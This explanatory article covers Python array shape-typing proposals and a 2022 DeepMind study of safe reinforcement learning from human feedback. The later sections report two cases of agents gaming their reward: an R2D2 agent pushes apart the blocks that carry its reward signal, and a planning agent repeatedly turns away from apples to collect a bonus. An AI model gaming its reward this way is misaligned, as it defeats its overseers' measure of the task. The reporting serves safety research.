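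- Array libraries would have to adopt the new annotations. Much of their code is in C or C++, and their developers have little reason to rework it for the minority of programmers who use type checkers.
- Stubs avoid that problem, but tools that check a running program can't easily read them.
- An array type with a fixed list of parameters is hard to extend. If a library later wanted to describe how an array sits in memory, it could not add this without breaking existing code.

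Curry preferred Annotated, an existing Python feature that lets programmers attach any note to a type. It needs no help from the libraries.

A member of NumPy's core team replied that Curry was wrong about NumPy, which is closely tied to Python, and that Python itself has types written in C that support annotations. Another reply, apparently from a co-author, pointed out that the trouble with stubs and the fixed list of parameters affects Python's types in general.

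Rahtz thought PEP 646 was good for Python, but that it was too early to say whether libraries should adopt it for arrays. They did not plan to urge TensorFlow to adopt it any time soon, and wanted to make it easy enough to try that people would find out what worked. They granted that separate classes for each number of dimensions might be good enough for that test. But Rahtz cared a lot about checking shapes without running the program, which Annotated would need new tools to do, while PEP 646 would work with standard type checkers.

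This reply is reasonable, but it does not resolve Curry's main worry. The language feature could succeed without shape checking becoming common, because shape checking also needs annotations for thousands of library functions.

PEP 646 cannot fully describe many of those functions. It has no arithmetic, so it can't express that repeating each element of an array of length N gives an array of length 2N. A function that reverses the order of the dimensions needs a separate definition for each number of dimensions. A class can have only one TypeVarTuple, because the division of labels between two would be ambiguous. Three labels, for example, could be divided in four ways.

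The authors planned to add arithmetic on shapes in a later proposal. After Rahtz and others presented the work to NumPy's developers in June 2021, Nunez-Iglesias (2021) complained about the arithmetic notation, in which A − B became Add[A, Multiply[Literal[-1], B]]. Python's official index, *Typing PEPs*, now lists PEP 646 as final but lists no finished proposal for arithmetic on shapes.

### Shape checking in 2026

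Python's draft announcement for version 3.11, *What's New in 3.11 section for typing PEPs*, was too optimistic in promising that type checkers would now catch shape bugs in code that uses NumPy and TensorFlow. Donker asked on NumPy's mailing list when the library would support shape annotations, but nobody answered in the thread. The last release listed in piwheels' *tensor-annotations* (2021) is from June 2023. In *Tensor typing meeting*, Rahtz had also proposed a break from the group's online calls because there had been nothing to discuss for a while.

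Many programmers who want shape checks use jaxtyping, which checks arrays while the program runs. They write the dimensions as a short string, such as "batch height width", and jaxtyping compares it with the actual arrays. This finds real size mismatches, but only in code that someone runs. jaxtyping's *FAQ* says the library deliberately doesn't use PEP 646 because static shape checking isn't yet practical. Among its reasons are that Python's types can't describe joining arrays or broadcasting (stretching one array to match another), and that somebody would have to maintain stubs for every library. These reasons are close to Curry's objections and to the limits that Rahtz and his co-authors acknowledged.

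Static checking has made progress since then, at least for PyTorch. Pyrefly's *Talk* (2026) describes an experimental feature in Pyrefly, a type checker from Meta. The feature combines a tensor type that takes any number of dimensions with arithmetic on their sizes. If a layer outputs 3 × n numbers and the next step splits them into three equal parts, the checker infers that each part has n. For functions too complicated for ordinary annotations, Pyrefly's developers write a short program that calculates the output shape from the input shape. PyTorch itself doesn't have to change, which deals with Curry's first objection.

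The developers tried the checker on a range of published models. According to the *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* (2026), the models averaged about 450 lines of code, 30 tensors with shape annotations, and 1.5 comments telling the checker to ignore an error. These are good results, but the developers chose the models themselves, and the figures measure how much code the checker can handle, not how many bugs it finds.

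The main obstacle to everyday use is Python's newer syntax for type variables, which makes Python evaluate some annotations when the program starts. An expression such as 4 * n then causes an error because n is a type variable, not a number. Programmers can avoid this by using the older syntax with a modified type variable that Pyrefly supplies, or by writing the dimensions as text in jaxtyping's style.

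## Learning to avoid danger from imagined situations, 2022

Rahtz did the work on array shapes while at DeepMind. The earliest dated link between Rahtz and the company is the specification gaming post, which Krakovna and colleagues published on DeepMind's blog on 21 April 2020. In its January 2019 notice, CHAI mentioned another intern's new job at DeepMind but no new job for Rahtz, so they probably joined in 2019 or early 2020. In June 2020, posting in *Shape checking welcome* as mrahtz (2020), Rahtz described array-typing work by "a group of us at DeepMind" and planned to spend two weeks on it full-time during a company hackathon.

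CHAI's staff page and an undated copy of Rahtz's GitHub profile on Ecosyste.ms both list Rahtz as a research engineer at DeepMind, without giving a team. Rahtz was still contributing to Google's AI work in 2025, when the company credited them among more than 3,000 people for its Gemini 2.5 language models. Google listed the names in random order and without roles, so the credit doesn't show what Rahtz did.

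In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (January 2022), Rahtz and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated arena while avoiding dangers it had not learned about by trial and error. Rahtz was the first author. Of his co-authors, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar, Zachary Kenton and Shane Legg were also at DeepMind, and Jan Leike was by then at OpenAI.

### Learning about a cliff without driving off it

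An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that something is dangerous by doing it. In *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, a short post about the paper, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would have to drive off a cliff to learn not to. Safe exploration means learning a task without entering dangerous states.

Preference learning doesn't solve this problem, because the car still has to go over the cliff before anyone can object.

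ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation, lets mistakes happen in a learned simulator instead of the real environment. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan, Sergey Levine, Legg and Leike introduced it in 2019. The simulator is a dynamics model, which predicts what an agent will observe after a sequence of actions. The system uses it to generate behaviour, a person scores that behaviour, and a reward model learns from the scores. The agent acts in the real environment only once the person is satisfied with the reward model.

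Random behaviour would waste much of the person's time. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe four kinds of clip that the system looks for instead:

- clips on which several reward models disagree;
- clips with a high predicted reward, which may reveal that the prediction is wrong;
- clips with a low predicted reward, which are likely to show danger;
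- clips unlike any the system has produced before.

The first test used a flat map with a goal and a trap. Agents trained in the lower left corner but started the evaluation in the upper right, near the trap. Older methods learned from what the agent did during training, so they found the goal quickly but never learned about the trap. ReQueST generated imagined paths through the trap, got scores for them, and produced an agent that avoided it completely. It also beat the older methods on a simple image-based car-racing game.

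In both tests a program supplied the scores in place of a person. The dynamics models learned from random exploration, which could itself be unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues wanted to know whether the method would work in a 3D world, with real people supplying all the data.

### How the 2022 version works

The arena has two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent sees a first-person picture of 96 × 72 pixels and eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode lasts up to 900 steps, or about 15 seconds. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, it has to avoid touching two red blocks. Each version comes in three sizes, and the smaller arenas leave less room for error.

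First, twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena using a keyboard, and made about 15,000 recordings in total. Rahtz and colleagues told them to stay safe but to go everywhere, look at things from many angles, and eat apples only some of the time. If the contractors had always walked straight to the apples, the recordings would have shown little of the rest of the arena.

The dynamics model learned from these recordings. It compresses the frames so far into a list of numbers that represents the current situation, updates the list for each new action, and turns the updated list back into a picture. Training reduced the difference between predicted and real pixels. Small errors can build up over a long sequence, so Rahtz and colleagues trained the model on predictions up to 150 steps ahead. This took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

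Next, a contractor watched 50-frame clips that the dynamics model had generated from random actions, and drew 500 reward curves with a mouse. The height of the curve showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. It was zero when no apple was in view, rose as the agent approached one, and dropped to the minimum as soon as the agent got too close to the edge or a block, even if an apple was nearby. A reward model then learned to predict the height of the curve from a single frame.

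Random actions show only some of the situations that matter, so the system searched for more useful clips. It calculated how a small change in each action would change the predicted reward, adjusted the actions, and repeated. It optimized half of the new clips for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest. The contractor drew 200 more curves, which brought the total feedback time to 10 person-hours, and the reward model was retrained.

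The finished agent has no trained policy. It plans as it goes, a technique called model predictive control. From its current position it tries out 128 random sequences of 100 actions in the dynamics model. Each sequence turns one way for a while and then moves forward. The reward model scores every predicted frame, and the agent adds up the scores, with a discount factor of 0.99:

total = r₁ + 0.99 × r₂ + 0.99² × r₃ + … + 0.99⁹⁹ × r₁₀₀

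The agent carries out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest total, then plans again from wherever it is.

Suppose each plan had only three steps. A plan with predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.2 + 0.495 + 0.784 = 1.48. A plan with predicted rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and −1 scores 0.6 + 0.693 − 0.980 = 0.31. The second plan is better for the first two steps but ends in danger, so the agent picks the first plan.

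All this planning is slow. With the work spread over 50 machines, an episode of 15 seconds took about 15 minutes.

### At the cliff edge

Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with R2D2, a standard deep RL algorithm that learns by acting in the arena. R2D2 received the true score, one point for each apple and minus one for a fall. They trained R2D2 ten times with different seeds. For ReQueST, they trained three reward models with different seeds and evaluated each one five times, with 100 episodes each time.

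The ReQueST agent had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events than R2D2. Even in its best case, R2D2 fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. R2D2 learned the task better, eating all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

All of ReQueST's falls during training happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues admit that they didn't try very hard to prevent these, and suggest that paying people to be careful could bring the number close to zero. That is plausible for an easy game, but they didn't test it.

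They tested whether the method needed those accidents by removing every recording that contained an unsafe state, training new models, and collecting new reward curves. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. This makes sense because the contractors gave the minimum score for getting too close to the edge, so the reward model could learn where the danger was without an example of a fall.

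The detailed curves also mattered. When people instead labelled moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success.

The difference in safety is large, but the method probably varies more than the ReQueST results show. The three reward models for each arena trained on the same curves and used the same dynamics model, whereas each of R2D2's ten runs learned the task from scratch. Another set of recordings or another contractor might have changed the ReQueST results more than a new seed did.

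R2D2 also had no help from people, while ReQueST used 170 hours of human help. A method that copied careful human players might have been just as safe. Rahtz and colleagues argue that an agent that copies is limited by the quality of its examples, whereas one that plans could in principle do better than people. They didn't compare ReQueST with a copying method, and their agent left a third of the apples uneaten.

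### The blocks that carry the reward

The second test concerned reward tampering. The environment sent R2D2 its reward by moving one of the two red blocks. A distance of one metre between the blocks meant a reward of zero, and each extra metre added one point.

If the agent pushed that block, the environment put it back on the next step, but if the agent pushed the other block, the distance stayed wrong until the end of the episode. Pushing it half a metre outwards would give the agent an extra 0.5 points at every step, or 50 points over 100 steps, compared with 3 points for eating all the apples.

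R2D2 learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible and barely did the task. The tampering also hid the rewards for apples, because the signal was already at its maximum. Only ReQueST could collect apples in this arena, though it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the first test. The blocks were often on the way to the apples, and the smaller arenas left little room to go around them.

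This demonstrates the problem well, but the agents trained with the two methods did not have the same incentive to tamper. ReQueST's reward came from a network that scored pictures, so moving a block couldn't increase it. The contractors had also marked the blocks as dangerous. The result supports keeping the reward out of the agent's control and telling the agent what to leave alone. It doesn't show that an agent would refrain from tampering with a reward mechanism it could control.

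### Turning away from the apple

The contractors' curves rewarded the ReQueST agent for being near an apple, so its best plan would have been to walk up to one and stay there. To make the agent eat it, Rahtz and colleagues manually added a bonus of 100 points, which the agent got whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This pattern was meant to show that the apple had disappeared because the agent had eaten it.

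An early bonus was large enough to change the agent's plans, because standing next to an apple for 100 steps could earn at most 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63 points. But the agent could also make the predicted reward fall by turning sharply away from the apple. It sometimes did this, looked back, and turned away again to collect another bonus.

The reward model processed one frame at a time, so it could not distinguish an eaten apple from one that was out of view. Recognising that an apple has been eaten requires some memory of earlier frames. Rahtz and colleagues concluded that they should have thought harder at the start about whether a single-frame model was enough.

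Other failures came from poor images. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. This also made it hard for the contractor to judge distances consistently, and the bonus depended on exact reward values. In a few cases the reward model didn't respond to an apple that was clearly in view.

The team investigated these failures in a way that resembles Rahtz's 2018 advice to get more out of each run. They could load a situation where the agent had failed into the dynamics model, steer with the keyboard, and watch how the predicted reward changed. They could also examine the plans the agent had rejected. In one episode, the agent turned away from a visible apple. The rejected plans included walking to the apple, but the reward model had assigned that plan no reward, so the fault was in the reward model and not in the search for plans.

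### What a real deployment would need

The most serious weakness for practical use is how Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings. They would have preferred to judge settings by the model's accuracy on curves held back from training, but this was a poor guide to the agent's performance. They therefore tested the agent in the "real" arena and kept the settings that worked best. They point out that nobody could do this in a real-world task, where a bad setting might cause an accident.

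The "close to zero" unsafe events reported for ReQueST cover only the final training procedure. The count includes the contractors' mistakes but leaves out anything unsafe the agent did while the team was choosing settings. The team tuned both ReQueST and R2D2 in the arena, so the comparison between them is not obviously unfair.

A good enough simulator would remove much of this difficulty. Developers could run the agent in it for complete episodes and deploy the agent only if it behaved well. The 2022 dynamics models did not stay coherent long enough or match the arena closely enough to allow this.

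ReQueST also needs people who can explore safely. Twenty contractors could share the work in the apple arena, but few people can safely fly a helicopter, and aerobatics would require recordings of the manoeuvres. The method works best when warning signs precede an accident, such as the edge of a platform getting closer. There is no warning when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because the cup is safe until the robot opens its grip. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises to porcelain.

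Finally, the method assumes that people can recognise danger when they see it. This is reasonable for cliffs and red blocks, but much less certain for a future system that tampers with its reward in a way people can't detect. Rahtz and colleagues say such cases will need better methods of human oversight.

### Later criticism and better simulators

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, mostly at the University of Southampton, later criticised ReQueST in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*. They argue that searching for informative clips takes too much computing and keeps a person waiting between rounds of feedback. They also point out that the agent can still enter unsafe states after deployment if the reward model has missed a safety requirement.

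Their method, DROPJ, presented at a 2026 conference, replaces the search with a person who plays inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and visits dangerous places on purpose. People then compare pairs of clips from this play and say whether each clip is safe. Rahtz and colleagues had also steered through their own simulator by hand, but to check its quality.

The safety answers change what the reward model learns. In ordinary preference learning, the label is 1 if the person prefers the first clip. DROPJ can reserve 1 for when the second clip is unsafe and use 0.75 when both are safe and the person prefers the first for another reason. With a label of 0.75, the training penalty is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance that the person prefers the first clip. By the formula in the first section, the clips' total rewards then differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. With a label of 1, a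 larger difference always lowers the penalty. Training therefore pushes the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart than those of two safe clips of different quality.

Kazantzidis and colleagues found that human play greatly reduced the computation needed and improved the agent's performance. They also found that the safety answers made the agent behave more safely but sometimes perform worse. Human play seems a clear improvement wherever a person can control the simulated agent. But their simulator needs recordings of past failures or controlled accidents, or at least of near-misses. Rahtz and colleagues' test with only safe recordings suggests that near-misses may often be enough.

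To test how much additional data would reduce the simulator's blurriness, Rahtz and colleagues trained dynamics models on up to 100,000 recordings of random actions. Predictions improved steadily, but the gains seemed to level off near 100,000 recordings, and the largest model still had some of the same faults. The researchers suspected that the network's design was the main limit and expected progress in image generation to help.

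Kazantzidis and colleagues write that simulators developed since the original ReQueST make more stable long predictions and handle more complex environments. They add that this later work either collected data by acting in the real environment, which could be unsafe, or relied on a ready-made reward function, both of which ReQueST was designed to avoid.

Sharper and more stable images would help with the shimmering apples and the inconsistent curves, and might let developers test an agent before deploying it. They would not have stopped the agent from turning away to collect its bonus, because even a perfect image of empty floor doesn't show whether the agent has eaten the apple.
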